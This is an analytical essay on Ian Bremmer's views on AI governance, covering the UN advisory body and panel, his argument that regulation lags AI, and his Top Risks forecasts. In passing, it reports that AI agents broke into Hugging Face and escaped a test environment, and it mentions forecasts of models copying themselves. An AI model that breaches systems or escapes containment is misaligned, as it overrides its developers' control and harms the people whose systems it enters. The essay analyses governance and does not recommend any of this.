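Bremmer has defended the UN more than any other venue, and he helped produce the UN work he is judging. He was a rapporteur of the Secretary-General's advisory body, which released its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. Around the same time he chaired a discussion of the report at a UN event and, on his own television programme, interviewed António Guterres, the Secretary-General who had convened the body.

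The advisory body recommended an international scientific panel on AI, a regular policy dialogue, an AI office within the UN secretariat, and a fund and training network to help poorer countries use the technology. It did not propose a new UN agency. One of its co-chairs, Carme Artigas, explained in GZERO Media's *What the UN sees in AI* that the members thought existing frameworks could be enough. They added that states might one day need an institution with powers to verify and enforce, if the risks grew serious enough. Of the three institutions Bremmer and Suleyman had proposed a year earlier, the report recommended only the scientific one.

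Bremmer explained the plan on The TED AI Show, a technology podcast, in TED's *The UN is speaking up about AI* (2024). A machine-made summary published under the same title does not identify who made each point, so the points are not safe to quote as his words. According to the summary, the UN wanted governments to reach a shared understanding of AI's opportunities and risks, as they had with climate change, so that effective rules could follow, and it was not trying to enforce anyone's behaviour. The summary also lists arms control agreements and a technology stability board, both ideas from the 2023 essay, which suggests that the conversation treated the UN's work as one part of a larger system.

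This modest case is consistent with what Bremmer wrote before the report. In Top Risks 2024, he and Kupchan called a panel modelled on the IPCC a "useful first step" that would take time and would not "fix" AI safety, just as the IPCC had not fixed climate change. Governments created the IPCC in 1988 and signed the first climate treaty four years later, so agreement on facts can lead to obligations fairly quickly, but emissions kept rising for decades.

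In Abu Dhabi in November 2025, he argued more broadly that the winners of the AI race would largely determine "what society looks like", and "that's kind of why you need the UN" (GZERO Media, 2025). He was right that the designers of a dominant AI system would gain great influence over other people's lives. But a panel that reports on risks and a forum where governments discuss them would not stop the winners from using that influence.

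UN member states endorsed the idea of both institutions in the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement on digital policy, and the General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Vilas Dhar, another member of the advisory body, credited its work for both in WNYC's *The U.N. Talks Artificial Intelligence*. The panel's 40 experts assess existing research and do not tell governments what to do. The United Nations University describes the dialogue as a regular exchange of views among governments, companies, academics and civil society. The Assembly scheduled its first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. Both institutions deal only with civilian AI, so they cannot take up the military side of the arms race that Bremmer and Suleyman wanted a separate body to prevent.

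In his interview with Bremmer, quoted in GZERO Media's *Can the UN get the world to agree on AI safety?*, Guterres made the usual argument that only the UN has the legitimacy to bring every country together. "Others have the power, others have the money," he conceded. Critics could use that concession against the UN. The United States is home to most of the leading AI companies, and its delegation in Delhi warned against centralised control of AI on the day Guterres promoted "science-led governance" there, as Forster (2026) reported for AFP. If the United States will not follow the UN's lead, the support of a hundred countries without frontier developers will not make up for it.

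The UN has also been slow, taking almost two years after it convened the advisory body to create the panel. The scientists the Bletchley summit brought together in November 2023 published an interim report within seven months and a full one by January 2025. A critic could reasonably ask why the UN needed a second panel.

Some experts prefer smaller or more narrowly focused meetings. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argued that smaller and regional gatherings had better prospects than a vast event such as the Delhi summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted separate talks on security risks, with technical experts present, because a meeting that also covers development, diversity and jobs produces weak results on all of them. He thought Washington would accept a narrow agenda more readily. The UN's agenda is deliberately broad because most of its members want access to AI at least as much as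 protection from it.

Bremmer's own standards give reasons both for and against working through the UN. He named the Security Council as an example of an institution too rigid for AI. He and Suleyman also wanted companies to be parties to any agreement, but only states vote in the General Assembly. A small group of rich countries, however, would not meet their demand for rules that apply everywhere, and the governments it excluded would have little reason to accept its findings. Inclusion matters most for establishing facts, which is the job the UN has taken on. But a few companies hold much of the best evidence about frontier models, and the General Assembly gave the panel no power to demand it.

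## His argument that governments are falling behind

Bremmer bases his assessments of particular laws and summits on a general argument he has made since 2023, that existing kinds of regulation will not keep pace with AI. He argues that AI advances faster than legislatures make laws, and that companies, rather than states, have the knowledge and control. He also argues that one ungoverned country or model can undo everyone else's rules, and that weak political will and rivalry between the United States and China make restraint harder.

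### AI advances faster than law

In 2023 Bremmer and Suleyman supported the claim about speed mainly with figures for computing power. They wrote that the computing power used to train the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for ten years, and that the leading models of 2023 used five billion times as much as those of a decade earlier. They added that each tenfold increase had brought abilities that few people predicted.

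Legislatures are much slower. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, was proposed in January 2012 and didn't apply until May 2018, more than six years later. At tenfold growth a year, the largest training runs would become about two million times larger in that time. The AI Act's high-risk duties, which have been postponed, will take even longer to go from proposal to application.

Marietje Schaake objected during GZERO's livestream on the 2024 forecast that a law doesn't become obsolete just because models get bigger. "We didn't need AI to understand that discrimination is illegal," she said, as quoted in GZERO Media's *AI regulation means adapting old laws for new tech* (2024). She made the same point about antitrust rules and national security. She argued that many of AI's problems are not new, and that governments mostly need to be proactive about responsibilities they already have.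 For example, if an employer's software rejects women because they are women, that is illegal whichever model the software uses.

Schaake is right about many everyday harms, but old laws only help if someone can prove a violation, and a rejected applicant rarely gets to see the software. Old laws also work badly when they require intent, as hacking offences usually do. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a prosecutor would have struggled to find anyone who meant it to happen. A court might still hold a company negligent, but only after the damage is done. Bremmer's point about speed is strongest for new dangers like this one.

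### Companies hold the knowledge and control

In a video summarising his essay with Suleyman, Bremmer said that governments "don't have the expertise" and "don't understand what these algorithms do". *The AI balance of power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, supports him, finding that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do. It adds that companies could use their position to set technical and safety standards that constrain later laws, or to cut a weaker state off from their models in a dispute over tax. The article quotes Bremmer's 2021 claim that technology companies exercise a form of sovereignty, so its support is not entirely independent.

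Regulators usually know less than the industries they regulate. For new medicines, the law deals with this by making drug companies run trials and hand over the results, and by letting the regulator refuse approval. Bremmer and Suleyman want the same burden of proof for AI. Governments' ignorance is therefore a good argument for that kind of law, and does not show that law can't work. A more serious difficulty is that AI developers cannot fully predict what their own models will do, so a regulator could learn everything a company knows and still not know enough.

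The claim about control is weaker. *The Compute Hierarchy*, from the Abu Dhabi research centre TRENDS, describes how AI physically depends on tens of thousands of chips in huge data centres, which need large supplies of electricity and water. All of this infrastructure sits on some government's territory and needs its permission. In his video of 31 August 2026, Bremmer discussed Americans' objections to data centres over zoning and energy costs. A local council can stop even a powerful company's data centre by refusing planning permission. Governments rarely use these powers to make AI safer, but that is more because they are unwilling than because they lack control.

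### One gap can undo the rest

Bremmer and Suleyman base their principle of impermeability on the assumption that a single gap can defeat a whole system of rules. "You can't have slippage," Bremmer said in 2023. By the summer of 2026 he had a commercial example, pointing out in GZERO Media's *Why AI needs a global referee* that startups already widely use Chinese models because they are cheaper and increasingly competitive with American ones. He argued that this makes unilateral regulation ineffective, presumably because customers could switch to a Chinese model if Washington heavily restricted American ones. He said that oversight "can't just be the US government" and can't just be the companies either.

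However, a dangerous gap could open in only a few places. TRENDS describes computing power as concentrated in "a remarkably small number of hands". People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it, according to GZERO Media's *ai governance*, a running list of its coverage. Rules that covered the main developers and chip suppliers in those two countries would therefore reach nearly all new frontier models, even if every other government did nothing. Rules in only one of the two would achieve less, but if a rival needed a year to match a restricted model, software companies would have that year to fix the flaws such a model could exploit.

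Bremmer is right that partial rules do little about models that people can already download and run on their own machines, because no regulator can recall every copy. But he is wrong if he means this to cover all of AI. It applies to a model that helps someone make a pathogen, which endangers people everywhere, but not to biased hiring software, because a French rule against such software protects applicants in France whatever other countries do.

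### Rivalry and weak political will

Bremmer offered the most recent evidence for this premise in 2026. At the Munich Security Conference in February, he said there was "literally zero trust" between the United States and China on AI (GZERO Media, 2026). In August he discussed Pax Silica, an American initiative to strengthen supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026) quotes him calling the initiative "good" and "overdue", but he questioned tying it to a choice between American and Chinese technology. He said many governments already worry about depending too much on the United States, and that Trump's policies "might not have staying power".

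Bremmer's favourite precedent, Cold War arms control, counts against the premise. In the 2023 video he recalled that the Americans and the Soviets hated each other but still discussed which weapons were too dangerous to develop. Rivals can agree on limits if both are frightened enough. The first treaty limiting nuclear tests came in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. That timing fits Bremmer's expectation that the United States and China will need a few crises before they cooperate.

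His view of the relationship has also changed quickly. In January 2026, Eurasia Group's *Top Risks 2026* (2026) dismissed imminent conflict between the two powers as a "red herring". Later that year he said in a video that their period of relative calm might be ending. Both judgments may have been right at the time, but relations that can worsen within a year can also improve, which makes them a poor basis for predicting that cooperation will keep failing.

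The four premises support a narrower conclusion than the one Bremmer draws. Existing kinds of regulation can handle many harms that occur within one country and involve a company its courts can reach. They are much less likely to handle frontier models that American and Chinese developers build in competition with each other, or dangerous models that anyone can download.

### The forecasts for 2024, 2025 and 2026

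Each January, Bremmer and Kupchan use parts of this argument in a prediction for the year. They ranked "Ungoverned AI" fourth among the Top Risks of 2024. Eurasia Group gave four causes for the governance gap, the difference between what AI systems can do and what rules and institutions can control.

They used "politics" to mean that governments would agree only on weak measures that companies could accept. They expected patchy testing of the most important models and no agreement on how to treat open-source ones. "Inertia" meant that leaders, whose attention is limited, would turn to other problems, especially when governing AI required hard trade-offs. "Defection" meant that governments and companies would break voluntary agreements, or never join them, as the rewards for acting alone grew.

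The fourth cause was the speed of the technology. Bremmer and Kupchan wrote that AI's capabilities were doubling roughly every six months, three times faster than Moore's law, the rule of thumb for progress in computer chips. That is hard to check because AI capability, unlike the number of transistors on a chip, has no agreed unit of measurement. They also expected OpenAI to release GPT-5 in 2024 and a further breakthrough to make it obsolete within months, but GPT-5 didn't come out until August 2025. They were still right that AI would improve quickly, since OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, o1, in September 2024.

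The chapter is gloomier than the essay of five months earlier. Bremmer and Kupchan called AI "well beyond plausible containment". They thought governments should identify the business models driving its expansion and constrain the incentives behind them, but expected that no mechanism available soon would "come close" to doing so. The two dangers they singled out for the year were disinformation, which could disrupt elections in which four billion people were due to vote, and the spread of powerful AI to more countries, companies and rogue actors.

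GZERO Media's *A look back at the Top Risks of 2024* scored the forecast a year later. Willis Sparks, who wrote it, disclosed that he had contributed to the Top Risks reports for 20 years. He wrote that AI had distorted politics in places such as Romania, South Korea and Pakistan, but that it was still in its infancy and far greater disruptions were surely ahead. He thought Elon Musk's influence on Trump made them more likely. Sparks was more generous about the forecast on Ukraine, which he called "another strong call". He restated the main prediction about AI, that regulatory efforts would falter, but did not assess it in his verdict.

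Bremmer and Kupchan were more accurate about some causes in that prediction than others. The politics of 2024 went much as they expected, and at the Seoul summit companies made promises whose limits they set themselves. Defection came slightly late, when the United States refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025. The EU was the main exception, because its AI Act entered into force during the year. Inertia was the weakest of their four causes. Leaders never lost interest in AI, and by the Paris summit they were competing to announce investments in it. Their focus had shifted from AI's risks to its profits, which Bremmer and Kupchan had described better in their discussion of defection.

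Bremmer's firm, Eurasia Group (2025), ranked "AI unbound" eighth among its top risks for 2025. It expected new models to act autonomously and copy themselves while most governments chose lighter regulation and international cooperation faltered. The year before, it had ranked AI fourth and predicted that governments would try to regulate it and fall short, but now it expected many governments to try less. The week the 2025 list came out, Bremmer called AI "fantastic technology" but added that regulation was not "keeping up with the innovation", according to CBS News' *International leadership, Trump's presidency and AI named as geopolitical risks for 2025* (2025). The lower ranking doesn't show that he had become less worried about AI, because a ranking also depends on the other risks, and Trump's return had added several new ones to the list.

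The AI chapter of Top Risks 2026, "AI eats its users", again ranked eighth, but its main concern had moved from missing rules to the way companies make money. Bremmer and Kupchan predicted that some AI companies, under pressure to raise revenue and justify very high valuations, would adopt "extractive business models" that threaten social and political stability. They still complained that AI had next to no governance. The new focus follows from their 2024 advice to look at business models and from Bremmer's long-standing complaint about social media. It also strengthens Schaake's objection, because consumer protection and competition authorities have for decades dealt with companies that exploit their customers, and they don't need to understand how a model works to recognise a misleading subscription or an abusive use of personal data.

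### What he said from August to November 2026

In his video of 31 August 2026, according to GZERO Media, Bremmer said that almost nobody was governing AI, although it had become one of the most politically charged issues in America. Over a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, and figures such as Bill Gates, had urged the US government to slow AI development, and he was "increasingly convinced that they are right". He doubted that a slowdown would happen, because political leaders lacked expertise, companies were unwilling to regulate themselves and China showed no sign of pausing.

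He used the Hugging Face break-in to illustrate the "paperclip problem", named after a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips pursues that goal so single-mindedly that it destroys everything else. This was a change of emphasis. In 2023 he had told the San Francisco panel that he had very little interest in discussing human-level AI.

In June, after Anthropic again raised the idea of a slowdown, the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) had attacked the case for one. It noted that humans were still around three years after the first well-known call for a pause, and that American unemployment was only 4.3 per cent despite warnings that AI would eliminate all jobs. Those are fair points against people who predicted quick disaster, but they don't answer Bremmer, who based his case on an AI system that had already escaped its test environment.

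Public alarm grew in September. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned about the dangers of AI in an X post that drew more than 150 million views in two days, Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Bremmer responded with several short pieces. In the first, a video on 14 September, he explained why the most publicised dangers may not deserve the most concern, according to GZERO Media's *The AI risks being ignored* (2026). Two days later, in *AI will kill us all. Or it won't*, whose headline adds that the answer depends on whom you ask and when, Bremmer (2026) analysed the wave of doomsday rhetoric.

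He then put more weight on people than on machines. AI probably won't end the world on its own, according to the summary of his video in GZERO Media's *AI is changing the doomsday equation* (2026), but it may make it easier for humans to trigger a catastrophe they can't control. A panel he joined at the UN on 24 September had a similar theme, summarised in GZERO Media's *The real risk of AI is how humans use it* (2026). This emphasis is a little at odds with the paperclip problem, in which nobody needs to intend harm. The two worries are compatible but call for different rules. To stop people misusing AI, a government might control who can use the most dangerous models. Those controls wouldn't stop an agent from escaping its own developer, so the government would also need rules on how companies test and contain their systems.

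On 28 September Bremmer returned to the premise that the two powers are rivals and explained why he saw them moving towards confrontation, according to GZERO Media's summary. GZERO's summaries of his interviews with António Guterres that month and Ben Buchanan in November include only the guests' views.

### Whether he changed his mind

The 2023 essay's subtitle asked whether states can learn to govern AI before it is too late. "Their answer is yes," according to GZERO Media's staff summary, *Making rules for AI … before it's too late*. Bremmer's own words were more conditional. In his GZERO Media column on the essay, he wrote that if governments didn't get it right soon, "it's possible they never will". In the video, he said he did not believe anyone could set up US-Chinese cooperation "today". He wanted officials and company leaders to start talking so they would have a "toolkit" ready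 when the first crises came.

Governments have mostly not met those conditions. The 2026 break-in was the sort of early crisis he had in mind, and in his account Washington and Beijing had no trust in each other, let alone a toolkit. His complaint that almost nobody is governing AI is consistent with his earlier view that states could govern it, since he had not predicted that they would. He does not seem to have given up on the idea. In the summer of 2026 he was still arguing that governments will need to find ways to monitor AI, warn each other of threats and prevent harmful uses.

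Bremmer changed his mind about the remedy. In 2023 he warned against stifling innovation, but by August 2026 he increasingly agreed with the people calling for a slowdown. When AI advances faster than the law, governments can either speed up rulemaking or slow AI down. The flexible institutions proposed in the essay were mainly meant to speed up rulemaking, and Bremmer appears to have lost confidence that they would be enough.

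A slowdown needs more cooperation than those institutions did, at least at the start. Governments could set up a scientific panel without China's full support, but the United States is unlikely to hold back its companies while Chinese ones catch up. Bremmer also never specified what he meant by "soon". By his own account, the task gets harder every year that governments wait. At some point the answer to the essay's question must therefore become no, and he has not said what would convince him that it had.
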